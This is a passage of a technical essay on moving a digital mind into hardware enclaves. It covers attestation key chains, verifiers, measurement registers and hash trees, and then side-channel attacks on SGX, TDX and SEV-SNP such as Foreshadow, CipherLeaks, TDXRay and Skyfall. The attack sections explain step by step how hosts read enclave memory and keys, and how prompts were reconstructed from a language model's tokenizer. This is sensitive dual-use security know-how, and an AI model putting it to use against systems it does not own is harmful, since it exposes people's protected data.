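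Each chip derives these keys from a secret root seed that AMD put in it during manufacture. The start-up code hashes the root seed repeatedly to produce a chain. If *T*<sub>v</sub> is the seed for version *v*, then

*T*<sub>v−1</sub> = H(*T*<sub>v</sub>)

Newer firmware therefore gets a seed that has gone through fewer hashes. Suppose there were only five versions, and H meant "square the number and keep the last three digits". A chip with the root seed 787 would have this chain:

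| Firmware version | Calculation | Seed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | root seed | 787 |
| 3 | 787² = 619,369 | 369 |
| 2 | 369² = 136,161 | 161 |
| 1 | 161² = 25,921 | 921 |
| 0 | 921² = 848,241 | 241 |

Suppose the server runs version 2, and a flaw in it lets the host learn the seed, 161. The host can calculate 921 and 241 from it, so it can sign as version 1 or version 0. To sign as version 3, it would need to work backwards to 369. With three digits it could try every number, but real seeds are far too long for that, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse a good hash function. When AMD fixes the flaw in version 3, Ada raises her minimum to 3, and the host can no longer use the stolen seed against her.

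The real chain has 256 positions, and Milan processors use three chains in a row, one each for the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the microcode. Each later chain starts from a value that the previous one produced, so the final key depends on all three versions. Before handing over to the bootloader, the start-up code blocks access to the root seed and erases the seeds of newer versions. It also hashes each layer's seed once more, together with a string of zeros, to keep the chains separate.

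Newer firmware can still calculate the seeds of older versions. AMD intended this because a server may need to keep signing with the older key after an update until it has a certificate for the new one. The report therefore gives both the version that is running and the version whose key signed it, and Ada should apply her minimum to the version whose key signed the report. Intel also ties keys to versions. The *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.4* describes a certification key unique to the processor and its trusted computing base.

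The chain depends on the secrecy of the root seed, which Shen and Qin extracted from Milan processors. Sakurai notes that the maker of an enclave processor knows either the attestation key or the secret it is derived from. AMD, or a thief with access to its records, could therefore sign a report for a chip without having the chip.

### Who should check

Checking a report is quick. Sakurai's measurements imply that it took about 14 milliseconds for a report from an Intel TDX server. It is more important that the verifier has a computer the host does not control and knows which firmware versions are safe.

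Ada is in a good position to do the first check. She knows which loader she sent, and if she does the check herself, nobody else needs to handle *K*. But the computer she is running on must be trustworthy too. If she already lives on a rented server without an enclave, that server's owner could alter her calculations and steal *K* as well. If she plans to move rather than just copy herself, she'll delete the original once the copy has started, leaving no original to check the server again.

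A trustee can keep checking after Ada has gone, and can follow security announcements full time. However, a trustee that holds *K* could collude with the host, which has the encrypted file, to decrypt the mind. Birkholz and colleagues allow several parties to fill one role together, so Ada could reduce this risk by splitting *K*. She would pick a random key *K*<sub>1</sub>, compute *K*<sub>2</sub> = *K* ⊕ *K*<sub>1</sub>, and give one part to each of two trustees. Nobody can learn anything about *K* from one part alone, and the loader could combine the parts once both trustees had approved the server.

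Ada could also demand that the trustee run its checking program in an enclave and attest to her first, which RFC 9334 describes as a stronger form of assurance. This arrangement protects her against a break-in at the trustee, but she still has to start with a computer she trusts for other reasons, such as having it in her own home.

The host should not be the trustee, though cloud companies do offer to check enclaves for their customers. In one of Sakurai's tests, Microsoft's attestation service checked a machine in Microsoft's own cloud. A hospital might accept that for convenience, but Ada would again have to take the host's word.

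Other copies of Ada could also do some of the checking. Suppose three copies run on different hosts' servers, and each sends the others a new nonce every hour. The measurement in the replies would not change, because it describes only what the host loaded at the start. But since the last check, the firmware version could have become unsafe, or AMD could have revoked the certificate. According to Asad and colleagues, the newest AMD reports also list which fixes for known flaws were active at launch and which are active now.

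A reply also shows that the enclave has had some processor time since the nonce was sent. In the comments on *Secure homes for digital people*, one reader suggested that a trusted agency periodically check that everyone was running and punish hosts that could not show it. Attestation would give such an agency only weak evidence of this, because the program that answers nonces could be running while the copy was paused.

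Intermittent checks leave gaps. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a system's state can change immediately after it produces its evidence, so a fresh nonce narrows the gap but cannot close it. If the copy runs a hundred times faster than a human brain, an hour between checks for the verifier is about four days for the copy.

It is also unclear what the verifiers should do when a check fails, since they cannot remove the copy from the enclave. RFC 9334 describes a watchdog, a protected timer that restarts a device unless the timer regularly receives fresh, favourable attestation results. Ada's loader could contain a similar timer that pauses the copy or erases it from memory unless a signed approval arrives each day. This would help if researchers announced a flaw that the host had not yet used, but a host that already controlled the enclave could remove the timer. A timer that erases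 the copy would also let the host destroy the copy by blocking a few messages, so pausing seems safer unless the mind would rather die than risk capture.

Copies on the same server could use local attestation, in which one enclave proves its identity to another on the same hardware. *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (2022) explains that the two enclaves can use the result to set up an encrypted channel. The copies could check each other often and with little overhead, but they would share a processor and a host, so whatever compromised one would probably compromise the other.

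Copies on different servers are more independent, though they have the same memories and may make the same mistakes. If all the servers use the same kind of chip, one flaw could expose them all. A host that captured one copy could use that copy's credentials to approve the others. At least one verifier should therefore run on a computer that no host owns.

### What the copy can tell from inside

When the copy starts, it will remember that Ada planned to release it only to a genuine enclave. It may well want to know whether she succeeded, and the obvious way to find out is to ask the machine.

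An ordinary program can check a processor's features with a single instruction. In a virtual machine, however, the hypervisor can intercept that instruction and return its own result. If a copy of a digital mind is running outside an enclave, the host can return a false result indicating that it is inside one.

The copy could ask for a signed attestation report instead. Fortanix, which makes enclave software, says in its documentation that an emulator of Intel's SGX could not produce a valid report, because it lacks the processor's secret key. But a host that can alter the checking program does not need a valid report. In *Private memory for KVM guests*, an exchange on the Linux news site LWN, ssmith32 (2022) asked what would stop a host from running the whole virtual machine on a simulated processor. Another reader replied that the host could not imitate the secret key but could patch the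 customer's checking code to accept a fake. The reader added that this did not matter, because the check was meant to be done by someone remote.

Intel had to explain to confused programmers why one of its sample programs reported successful remote attestation in simulation mode, when it should have failed. The sample included an imitation of Intel's attestation service that always returned success. A dishonest host could arrange the same result on purpose.

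The copy can't avoid this problem by doing the mathematics in its head, because its thoughts are also computations on the host's machine. The host could change the answer or the copy's memory of it. If the host fully simulated a processor, the copy might not notice the slowdown, because the host also supplies the clock.

An emulated mind receives evidence about the outside world through the same machine that runs it. One commenter under *Secure homes for digital people* proposed that such a mind should refuse to run unless it could post to a blockchain and watch it grow. A blockchain is a public record that many computers extend by doing large amounts of calculation. A malicious host could show the mind an old version of the record, but would need a great deal of computing power to extend it convincingly. The proposal assumes that the mind already controls its own environment and has computing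 power it can trust. Without those, the host could alter the program that checks the record with almost no effort.

A secret looks more promising. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, recommends that companies attest each enclave first and release a secret only to those that pass. Holding the secret then proves that attestation succeeded. Van Lare works for a company that sells this arrangement, and proposes it as a defence against relay attacks, in which an attacker answers a verifier with a genuine report from another machine. But the copy might apply the same logic to itself, reasoning that nobody could have decrypted it without *K*, that Ada released *K* only to an enclave that passed her checks, and that it must therefore be in such an enclave.

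Besides a successful check, the reasoning requires that nobody else has ever had the secret. In the copy's argument, the secret is the mind itself, so a single readable copy anywhere else would undermine the argument. *Secure homes for digital people* therefore includes a step for destroying any unprotected copies, qualified with the word "hopefully". A mind that had spent years on ordinary rented servers could not be confident that no former host had kept a backup.

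Ada can improve on this by choosing a new random phrase just before the transfer and sending it along with *K*. Someone who stole an older version of her would not have the phrase. Ada would have to memorise it before saving her state so that the copy could recognise it.

This also assumes that the copy's memory is genuine. A host with an older version of Ada could invent a phrase, add a false memory of choosing it and then present it to the copy. This might be easy with an AI system that keeps its memories in text files, but very hard with a brain emulation if nobody knows how to write a specific memory into a brain. Even then, the host might succeed without a false memory, by interfering with the copy's sense of recognition or by restarting the copy with different phrases and small changes until one attempt worked.

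In 2011 the security researcher Joanna Rutkowska released a similar scheme for laptops called Anti Evil Maid, in which a security chip reveals a phrase known only to the owner, and only if the right software has started. Garrett noted in a 2015 talk, *Beyond Anti Evil Maid*, that anyone able to observe the user could recreate the secret. The laptop's owner can still compare the phrase with a memory that the laptop cannot change, whereas the copy has to make the comparison inside the machine it is worried about.

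The phrase also gives the copy no evidence about what has happened since the phrase arrived. If the host breaks into the enclave a year later and moves the copy to an ordinary machine, the copy will still have the phrase. Ada could send a new phrase after each successful recheck, so that a copy stolen in March would lack the phrase for April, but the host could make the copy believe that it was still March.

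How much the phrase should reassure the copy depends on how likely it would be to have the phrase in each case. In odds form, Bayes' rule gives

odds of being in an enclave, given the phrase = prior odds × P(phrase | enclave) / P(phrase | no enclave)

Suppose the copy starts with odds of 9 to 1 that it is in an enclave, and that a copy in an enclave would certainly have the phrase. The odds rise to 900 to 1 if only one in a hundred unprotected copies would seem to have it, but stay at 9 to 1 if the host can give every unprotected copy the same experience. The copy cannot independently find out which case is closer to the truth.

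A thief might also run a thousand stolen copies. Philosophers disagree about whether a copy should then think itself more likely to be one of the thousand. The phrase cannot settle this question, because every copy remembers it.

A deceived copy could therefore follow the same steps that correctly lead a copy in a sound enclave to a true conclusion, and still be wrong. Like the encrypted mind in Christiano's scheme, a copy has to trust someone on the outside.

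In LWN's *But how will the virtual machine verify its host?*, a reader asked what the point of the technology was if a virtual machine could not verify its own surroundings. The technology protects Ada whether or not a copy could ever verify the server from inside. If the server fails her checks, she withholds the key *K*, and the copy never starts there.

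## What "unmodified" means in an attestation report

If the server passes Ada's checks, she knows that a genuine processor started her loader in an enclave. But the hash in the report does not cover her mind, because the loader decrypts the mind only after the processor has finished measuring. Her first premise, that the measurement identifies the mind she means, is therefore still false. Ada can make it true at the moment the copy starts by adding a step or two to the procedure. After that, the copy changes, as any mind does, and she has to decide which changes count as modifying it.

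### What the processor hashes

SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP all compute the measurement while the host is loading the enclave's first pages of memory, and they fix it before any code in the enclave runs. On an AMD server, the Secure Processor updates a running hash *D* for each page:

*D*<sub>new</sub> = SHA-384(*D*<sub>old</sub>, SHA-384(page contents), address, type, permissions)

SHA-384 is a standard hash function with a 384-bit result. Each value depends on the one before, so the final hash changes if the host alters one byte, puts a page at a different address or loads two pages in a different order. According to Asad and colleagues, the hash in a typical launch covers the virtual machine's firmware, the Linux kernel, a small initial file system and the kernel's start-up options. It also covers the starting values of the processor's registers, so the host cannot start the code at the wrong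 point without changing the hash.

Intel's two designs measure contents in smaller pieces. According to Intel's processor manual (2023), SGX hashes 256 bytes at a time, so a full page takes 16 calls, and the developer decides which pieces to include. Intel's specification for TDX lets the software that builds the virtual machine skip measuring the contents of a page that the machine will wipe before use.

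| | SGX | TDX | SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | MRENCLAVE, 256 bits | MRTD, 384 bits | launch digest, 384 bits |
| What it includes for every page | address, type, permissions | address | address, type, permissions |
| Which contents it includes | pieces the developer chooses | all, except pages the machine will wipe | all, except a few special types of page |
| Built-in registers for later measurements | none | four | none |

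Ada can use the hash she expects to identify which pages are exempt, but she cannot tell what the host put in them. If her loader reads one of these pages before wiping it, the loader could read something the host wrote.

None of these hashes covers what happens after the launch. The virtual machine can read files from a disk, download programs and rewrite its own memory without changing the measurement. The measurement also doesn't show what messages the machine receives or how fast the host runs it.

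### Adding the mind to the evidence

The simplest remedy is to write the hash of Ada's encrypted file into the loader. Before decrypting anything, the loader hashes the file the host supplied and stops if the hashes differ. Because the expected hash is part of the loader, a loader for any other file would have a different measurement. Ada can also have the loader put the file's hash into the data the processor signs, along with the nonce and the public key. Asad and colleagues describe hashing as the standard way to fit a larger document into AMD's 64 bytes.

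TDX offers another way. Its four run-time measurement registers start at zero, and software inside the virtual machine can add an entry *x* to a register *R*, but only by this rule:

*R*<sub>new</sub> = SHA-384(*R*<sub>old</sub> ‖ *x*)

The symbol ‖ means that one string follows the other. Nobody can remove an entry without restarting the virtual machine. Suppose the firmware records the kernel's hash *k*, and the kernel then records the mind's hash *m*. If the kernel had also started an unknown program with hash *p* in between, the register would hold a different value:

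```
kernel, mind:           H(H(0 ‖ k) ‖ m)
kernel, program, mind:  H(H(H(0 ‖ k) ‖ p) ‖ m)
```

The kernel records each program before starting it, so the unknown program cannot prevent its own entry. A verifier with the list of entries can recompute the register's value and find *p*. This works only while the kernel is uncompromised, because an attacker who took it over later could stop it from adding entries.

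The hardware does not determine what each register records. Cheng and colleagues list the kernel's start-up options under register 1, while *SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, lists them under register 2. Ada's trustee would need to know which convention her software followed. Register 3 is generally free for other uses. In the system described in *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026), it records the configuration and key of a management program, so a host cannot substitute its own program without being detected. Since version 6.16, the Linux kernel (2025) has let software inside a TDX virtual machine read these registers and add to them as if they were files, so a copy's own software could use one.

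### Knowing what a hash stands for

To check a hash, a verifier needs to know what should have produced it. Asad and colleagues mention a tool that calculates the expected AMD measurement from the firmware, the kernel, the other start-up files and the number of virtual processors. The result matches only if each component is byte-for-byte identical to the server's.

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file. Many builds are not, for example because they insert the current time or fetch the latest version of a library. If the loader's build is reproducible, Ada's trustee can read the source code, compile it and check that it gives the same measurement as the report. Otherwise, the trustee has to rely on whoever compiled it. A match identifies the program but doesn't show that it is safe, since a program with a back door also has a valid hash.

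This method does not work for the mind itself, which has no source code to read. An emulation begins with a scan of one brain at one time. Someone might be able to repeat an AI system's training exactly, but to reproduce the current system they would also need everything it had experienced since. The trustee therefore has only Ada's word that the hash of her file represents Ada. If somebody had altered her before she saved the file, every later check would still succeed.

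### Hashing a petabyte

Suppose Ada's state fills one petabyte, an eighth of the figure the Future of Humanity Institute's roadmap gives for an emulation of individual neurons and their connections. Hashing it at 10 gigabytes a second takes about 28 hours. Ada can carry on as usual while her computer hashes the saved file, but the loader has to repeat the hash before it starts the copy. To hash the copy again later, the loader would have to pause it for more than a day, because its memory would otherwise change during the calculation.

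A hash tree reduces the delay by letting different servers hash different parts of the state at once. The software divides the state into pages of 4,096 bytes and hashes each one. It then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left. A petabyte contains about 244 billion pages, slightly under 2<sup>38</sup>, so the tree has 38 levels above the page hashes. If 435 servers each held 2.3 terabytes of the state and hashed it at 10 gigabytes a second, they would finish in about four minutes.

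When one page changes, the software rehashes that page and then computes one new hash on each level above it, about 38 in all. With 32-byte hashes, the whole tree takes up about 16 terabytes, or 1.6 percent of the state.

How much this saves depends on the kind of mind. The weights of an AI system roughly like today's stay fixed while it runs, so only its working memory and notes would need new hashes. An emulation recalculates the electrical state of every simulated neuron at each time step. If those values were spread over all its pages, nearly every page would change thousands of times a second, and the tree would save almost nothing. The strengths of the emulation's connections probably change more slowly, so it could store them on separate pages and update a tree for those pages alone.

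### Bits, behaviour and identity

A matching hash shows that two files have identical bits. Ada may care more about identical behaviour, meaning the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs. She probably cares most about whether the copy is still the same mind, with her memories, character and concerns. A copy can meet one of these standards without meeting another.

Identical bits don't guarantee identical behaviour, even with identical inputs, because computers round their results. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Two servers that divide the work differently may add the same numbers in different orders. In a brain simulation, a difference that small could grow until a neuron fired on one server and not on the other.

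Programs with different bits can behave identically, for instance when someone compiles the same code for two kinds of processor. But no general method can decide whether two programs always behave alike, and nobody could test a mind on every possible conversation.

The idea of the same mind is looser than both. Ada's state and behaviour change overnight, and she still wakes up as Ada. Philosophers disagree about how much change a person can survive, and about whether a copy is the original person or only someone exactly like her. An attestation report can't settle either question because it gives evidence only about bits, and Ada has to infer anything beyond that.

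### Four hard cases

If a disk error flips the least significant bit in the strength of one of Ada's connections, the change is almost certainly harmless, but the hashes no longer match, so the loader stops. The evidence can show only that this isn't the file Ada sent. A hash tree can also locate the damage. Starting at the root, Ada's computer and the loader compare hashes and follow the branch that differs, reaching the changed page after 38 levels. Ada can then resend four kilobytes instead of a petabyte. Strictness does her little harm at this stage because she still has the original.

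Strictness is a bigger problem when it rejects changes that Ada would welcome, such as a repaired loader. AMD lets a customer sign the expected measurement in advance, and the Secure Processor cancels the launch if the actual measurement differs. The report includes a hash of the signer's key, so a verifier can accept any version that a trusted signer has approved. SGX has a similar field. Ada's trustee could approve a repair that Ada had never seen, but a thief with the trustee's key could approve malicious code.

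In the next case, the copy is exact, but the host lies to it or torments it. The report would be the same if the copy were among friends. Asad and colleagues explain that a virtual machine generally cannot validate the data it gets from a device, because the hypervisor controls the devices. If the copy already has its friends' keys, encryption and signatures protect their messages, but they don't help with a camera in the host's building or a simulated body whose sensations the host supplies. If the program that simulates the body runs inside the enclave, the loader's evidence can cover that program too, but the report still can't show that what the copy hears from outside is true or kind.

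The host could also run an exact copy at a thousandth of normal speed. The copy would live through less than nine hours in a year, and a friend would wait almost three hours for an answer that would take ten seconds at normal speed. The launch measurement would again be the same.

The copy's software could notice the slowdown if the enclave was sound. TDX provides a counter that only goes up and that the virtual machine cannot alter. The host sets the counter's rate, between 100 megahertz and 10 gigahertz, when it creates the machine, and the machine can look it up. The software could compare the counter with the number of simulation steps it had completed. It should not rely on the date, which TDX calculates from a value the host supplies and which Intel warns is untrusted.

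A trustee could measure the speed from outside if the loader included the number of completed steps in the signed data. An emulation with 10,000 steps per simulated second should complete 864 million steps in a day at normal speed. If two reports a day apart differed by only 864,000 steps, the trustee would know that the host had run the copy at a thousandth of normal speed. The step count is stronger evidence than an answer to a nonce, but it would not make the host run the copy faster.

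The last case is a copy that has run on the server for a year. The launch measurement has not changed, but the copy has new memories and perhaps new opinions. Most people would call it the same mind that started, and would not say that anyone had tampered with it. Hashing its current state would not help the trustee detect tampering, because learning also changes the hash.

The two differ in how the change came about. Let *S*<sub>t</sub> be the copy's state at step *t*, *x*<sub>t</sub> the input it receives, and *C* the program that runs it. Christiano describes a long-running mind in the same way:

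*S*<sub>t+1</sub> = *C*(*S*<sub>t</sub>, *x*<sub>t</sub>)

A living mind is unmodified, in a useful sense, if every change since launch has come from its own program *C* acting on its own state and inputs. The commenter on *Secure homes for digital people* who suggested a special chip had much the same idea. A mind on that chip could still grow and learn, but only by its internal rules.

With the additions above, a report is evidence of the program *C* and the starting state *S*<sub>0</sub>, but not of each later step. An attacker who could overwrite the stored measurement could falsify the starting point as well. For the later steps, Ada relies on the enclave to have kept the host out since the launch.

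The copy could try to add evidence by recording the root of its hash tree in a run-time register every day. After a year, the trustee could quickly check the list of 365 entries against the register, but would not know what the entries should be. To find out, the trustee would have to run *C* again from *S*<sub>0</sub> with the same inputs, random numbers and rounding. That would create another mind that lived through the whole year, which is the kind of duplication Ada wants to prevent.

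Under this definition, the copy would count as unmodified even if the host changed its character by lying to it for a year, because the lies arrived as inputs.

### A virtual home under the same hash

Christiano's proposal deals with the inputs by binding the mind to a virtual home, a program that stands between the mind and everything outside. The occupant decides what the home is like, whether to hear a caller and how the caller appears. The occupant can also visit a virtual world that someone else runs and limit what that world makes them experience.

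Christiano would encrypt the mind and the home as one program. In an enclave, Ada could place both in one hash tree and write its root into the loader, so that a single measurement covered them. If the check succeeded, she would know that the copy was starting behind the filter she had chosen. The home's contents would change as the copy rearranged them, just as its memories do, so the rules for admitting messages should probably be in a separate part that stays fixed. Christiano expected that the home could use terabytes of memory before adding much to the cost of running a human-like mind.

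The home protects better against cruelty than against lies, because it can block a painful sensation, while a valid signature shows who sent a message but not whether the message is true.

One reply to the objection about solitary confinement was that two people could stay in their own homes and hold a call that felt like being in the same room, using signatures to recognise each other. But a hostile host can cut the connection. Another suggestion was to create companions, perhaps from a modified copy of oneself, or to choose them from a public collection of digital people with long records of good behaviour. A sceptic asked where a captive would get a trustworthy copy of anyone. Ada could avoid this problem by sending willing companions with the copy and including them in the hash tree, though they would then be at the mercy of the same host.

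The sceptic also pointed out that a digital mind running in its own encrypted environment inside someone else's would be slowed down by both. This is a serious objection to Christiano's cryptography but a minor one for enclaves, because they can run side by side.

Flaws in the home's software are a bigger worry. Christiano noted that an attacker could try trillions of malicious inputs until one made the home leak the mind's code. With the software engineering of 2021, he thought this would be fatal unless the home was extremely simple. He took some comfort in thinking that a secure home would probably be easier to write than fast enough cryptography. That doesn't help Ada, because enclaves are already fast and she would need the secure home from the first day. A reproducible build would let many people inspect the home's code before she left. If they found a flaw afterwards, the copy would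 need a repair, and anyone authorized to install repairs could also install a home that let the host in.

The host might also persuade the copy to hand over its own code. Christiano suggested that a mind could deny itself the ability to inspect its code, or restrict itself in other ways, but thought that enough persuasion would probably still get it into trouble. Ada could have the home require a trustee's signature before releasing any part of the copy. The host would then have to persuade or deceive the trustee as well, but the copy would also need the trustee's permission to move to another server.

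## Attacks that read what an enclave holds

Ada's second premise is that the host cannot read the copy. Researchers have been finding exceptions since 2015, the year Intel introduced SGX, and most of these attacks did not require breaking any encryption. An enclave shares circuits with the host's software and relies on the host to manage its memory, and both leak information. Some attacks show only what a program is doing, while others recover the exact contents of its memory. The most damaging leak for a mind may be a short key, because the host already has the whole mind on disk in encrypted form.

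### Page faults that the host controls

An operating system divides memory into pages and moves some of them to disk when memory runs short. If a program needs a page that is on disk, the processor triggers a page fault, which pauses the program and identifies the missing page to the operating system. SGX leaves managing pages to the host's operating system, so the host learns which page the enclave needs.

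Xu, Cui and Peinado (2015) showed in *Controlled-Channel Attacks* that a hostile operating system can infer a shielded program's data from its page faults. The operating system marks nearly all of the program's pages as absent and records the order of the faults, without seeing what the pages contain. A spell checker, for example, looks up each word in a dictionary in memory, and "river" leads to a different sequence of pages than "apple". An attacker with the same program and dictionary can work out these sequences on another machine, then use them to translate the recorded faults back into words. SGX processors were not yet on sale, so the researchers attacked two research systems that shielded programs in a similar way. They recovered complete text documents and the outlines of photographs.

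Intel designed TDX to prevent this by giving control of the relevant page tables to the TDX Module instead of the hypervisor. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a way around this protection. The hypervisor can still have the module block a range of pages, which is legitimately needed when reorganising or moving a virtual machine. When the virtual machine next touches a blocked page, the page's address is exposed to the hypervisor. Hornetz and colleagues also timed the shared caches, which narrowed the location from a 4,096-byte page to 64 bytes.

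Hornetz and colleagues tried this on language models in unmodified confidential virtual machines. Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer looks up each word or part of a word in a table and replaces it with a number. The lookup resembles the spell checker's, and anyone can obtain the table. The team reconstructed users' prompts from a single recording of memory accesses, with an average similarity of 91.5 percent for Llama 3.2 and 94.2 percent for Gemma 3. A GPU enclave would not have helped, because the main processor runs the tokenizer before the GPU receives anything.

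A host can learn still more if it can interrupt an enclave after every instruction. Intel added a defence against this single-stepping, and version 1.5.06 of the TDX Module stopped every known method. *TDXploit* (2025) then revived the technique with an accuracy above 99.99 percent, higher than attackers had achieved without the defence.

Intel and AMD leave it to customers to prevent this kind of leak. Intel replied in a security notice, *TDXRay* (2026), that software inside the enclave can prevent it by following Intel's advice on side channels. AMD's bulletin, also called *TDXRay* (2026), classes the techniques as known and outside the threat model of SEV-SNP. It recommends constant-time code, meaning code whose running time, sequence of instructions and memory addresses do not depend on any secret.

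### Repeated ciphertexts

Constant-time code hides which memory addresses a program accesses, but not whether the value at an address has changed. The server designs always encrypt the same value at the same address to the same ciphertext, as the example of Ada's "yes" and "no" showed. In *CipherLeaks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used this property to steal secret keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, even though the relevant code was written to be constant-time.

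Whenever an AMD virtual machine stops to let the hypervisor take over, the processor encrypts its registers and saves them at a fixed place in memory. The hypervisor could read that ciphertext. Suppose a calculation handles one bit of a secret key per round and keeps the bit in a register (the values here are invented):

```
Round:        1      2      3      4      5
Ciphertext:   a7…    a7…    3c…    a7…    3c…
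Key bit:      0      0      1      0      1
```

The hypervisor sees only two different ciphertexts, so one must stand for 0 and the other for 1. It can try both possibilities and keep the key that works.

AMD responded by mixing a random value into the saved registers. The following year, Li, Wilke and colleagues showed that the same weakness affected the rest of a virtual machine's memory. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) made the attack more powerful by exploiting the hypervisor's ability to move encrypted pages. When a page moves, the hardware re-encrypts its contents for the new address. If a secret and an attacker's guess have both been encrypted at the same address, matching ciphertexts confirm the guess. An attacker who can test a small piece of a password at a time does not have to guess the whole password at once.

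Asad and colleagues think AMD's ciphertext hiding has closed this channel on current processors, but not on older ones or wherever the feature is off. TEE.fail, an interposer attack, still collects ciphertext at the memory slot. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, reported that it defeats the latest enclaves from Intel, AMD and Nvidia.

### Foreshadow

*Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that recovered the contents of SGX enclaves byte by byte. Two teams discovered the attack independently and published it that August.

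The attack depends on speculative execution. To save time, a processor starts work on later instructions before it has finished checking earlier ones. If a check fails, the processor discards the results, but any data that the discarded instructions fetched stays in the cache, where it is quicker to read. On the affected Intel processors, this happened:

1. The host marked a page of enclave memory as absent, and a program outside the enclave tried to read a byte from it. The processor should have stopped with a page fault.
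2. Before the fault took effect, the processor used the physical address still recorded for that page. If the byte was in the L1 cache, the smallest and fastest cache, the processor passed it to the next instructions without enforcing the enclave's protection.
3. Those instructions used the byte to choose one of 256 places in the attacker's own memory and read from it. For a byte of 77, they read place 77.
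4. The processor discarded the results, but place 77 remained in the cache. The attacker timed a read from each place, and the fastest one revealed the byte.

Memory encryption did not stop the attack, because data in the caches is unencrypted. The attack required the data to be in the L1 cache, but the host could put it there using an SGX instruction that brought an enclave's page back from storage and decrypted it. The host could therefore read an enclave's memory page by page, even when the enclave was not running, including the register values that the processor had saved at the last interruption.

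The researchers then attacked the quoting enclave, the Intel program that signs SGX's attestation reports. The enclave kept its attestation key in a file on disk, encrypted with a 128-bit key that only that enclave on that processor could obtain. By reading the encryption key, the researchers could decrypt the file, take the attestation key and forge reports. Intel had designed the signatures to conceal which chip in a large group had made them, so one stolen attestation key cast doubt on reports from the whole group.

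Intel's microcode update made the processor clear the L1 cache when it left an enclave. This did not protect enclaves when hyper-threading was on, because two programs then run on one core at the same time and share its L1 cache. The update therefore let a verifier check whether hyper-threading was on and refuse the machine if it was. It also raised the platform's security version, from which the processor derives its keys, and Intel issued new attestation keys to updated machines. Later processors removed the flaw from the hardware, but none of these fixes could recover secrets that a host had already read.

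### Skyfall

In November 2026, a team from ETH Zurich and Google published Skyfall, another attack that reads unencrypted data from the L1 cache, this time on AMD processors running SEV-SNP.

The attack extends a group of flaws called Transient Scheduler Attacks, which AMD disclosed in July 2025. As *SKYFALL* (2026) explains, an AMD processor guesses where data is in the L1 cache by using a short hash of its address, and checks the full address afterwards. Two addresses can have the same hash, so the processor can guess wrong and briefly work with the wrong data. An attacker can learn about that data from the timing. Researchers already knew about these collisions between virtual addresses, which ordinary software uses. *SKYFALL* shows that the processor also computes the hashes from physical and internal addresses, so the address of protected data could collide with one that the attacker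 controls.

The data still had to be in the cache. The team found that when a hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start, the processor loads part of the machine's saved state before the failure and then skips the usual cleanup. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team recovered saved register values and a disk-encryption key from a test machine. The attack requires control of the hypervisor, which any host has.

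For the test, the researchers altered the virtual machine's kernel so that it paused while the key was in the registers, which is help a real attacker would lack. They say that a hypervisor could instead use SEV-Step, a published single-stepping technique, to advance an unaltered machine to the same point. That is plausible given how well single-stepping has worked elsewhere, but they did not use it when they demonstrated the key theft.

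AMD lists corrected microcode dated August 12, 2026, and planned to give server makers the firmware for Skyfall in November. A server's owner then has to get the update from its maker and install it. Ada can't count on a hostile host to do that, but she can refuse to send *K* to a server whose report shows older microcode. Before the announcement, she might not have known which version to demand, though AMD had known of the flaw for at least three months.

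The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that AMD first considered its Zen 5 processors immune to two of the Transient Scheduler Attacks, then corrected itself. Neither Google nor AMD reported that anyone had exploited the flaws. To complete the repair on Google's cloud, customers have to stop their virtual machines and start them again, because rebooting the operating system is not enough. If a copy of Ada needed a similar repair, she would have to repeat much of the transfer, with a new attestation report and another key release.

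### Copying a mind and copying its key

The attacks so far have mostly taken keys and short texts, while a mind might fill a petabyte. Suppose a flaw lets the host read 10 kilobytes a second, a round figure chosen for illustration. A petabyte is 10<sup>15</sup> bytes, so copying it would take

10<sup>15</sup> ÷ 10<sup>4</sup> = 10<sup>11</sup> seconds, or about 3,200 years.

| What the host reads | Size | Time at 10 kilobytes a second |
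|---|---|---|
| A 256-bit key | 32 bytes | 3 milliseconds |
| A million words of notes | 6 megabytes | 10 minutes |
| An AI system with a trillion one-byte parameters | 1 terabyte | 3 years |
| An emulation that fills a petabyte | 1 petabyte | 3,200 years |

The size of an emulation protects it less than the last row suggests. If its state is spread over 435 servers and the host can exploit the same flaw on all of them at once, reading it would take a little over seven years instead of 3,200. The host could pause the copy to keep its state from changing during that time. Each server also has many processor cores, and a faster leak would shorten the time further.

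An attacker may not need every byte of an AI system. *HyperTheft* (2024) used ciphertexts from a protected neural network to construct new weights that made another network behave much like the original. The networks in that study were far smaller than a digital mind, and nobody knows whether the method would work at that size. But a rough imitation of Ada might be enough to predict or impersonate her.

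The first row describes the greatest danger, because with *K* the host could decrypt its stored petabyte in just over a day. The attack on Intel's quoting enclave worked the same way on a smaller scale, since 16 bytes were enough to decrypt the critical file.

Ada can reduce this risk by limiting how long the keys exist. The loader should erase *K* as soon as it has decrypted the copy. It should also erase its own secret key *sk*<sub>E</sub>, because the host may have recorded the encrypted message that delivered *K* and could decrypt it with *sk*<sub>E</sub> years later. If the loader removes every trace of both keys, the host cannot recover them by using a flaw it learns about afterwards.

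The copy will probably want to save itself to disk in case the power fails, and it will need another key to encrypt those saves. Ordinary disk encryption keeps its key in memory while the machine is running, and Skyfall took a key of this kind. The copy could instead encrypt each save with a new random key, encrypt that key with the trustee's public key, and erase the unencrypted key. The enclave would then hold nothing that could open an old save. But the copy would need the trustee's help to restart, and a host reading memory during a save could still get that save's key.

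### What access patterns might reveal

Even a host that never gets a key might learn a good deal about what the copy is thinking. The evidence comes from language models, and applying it to digital minds is an inference.

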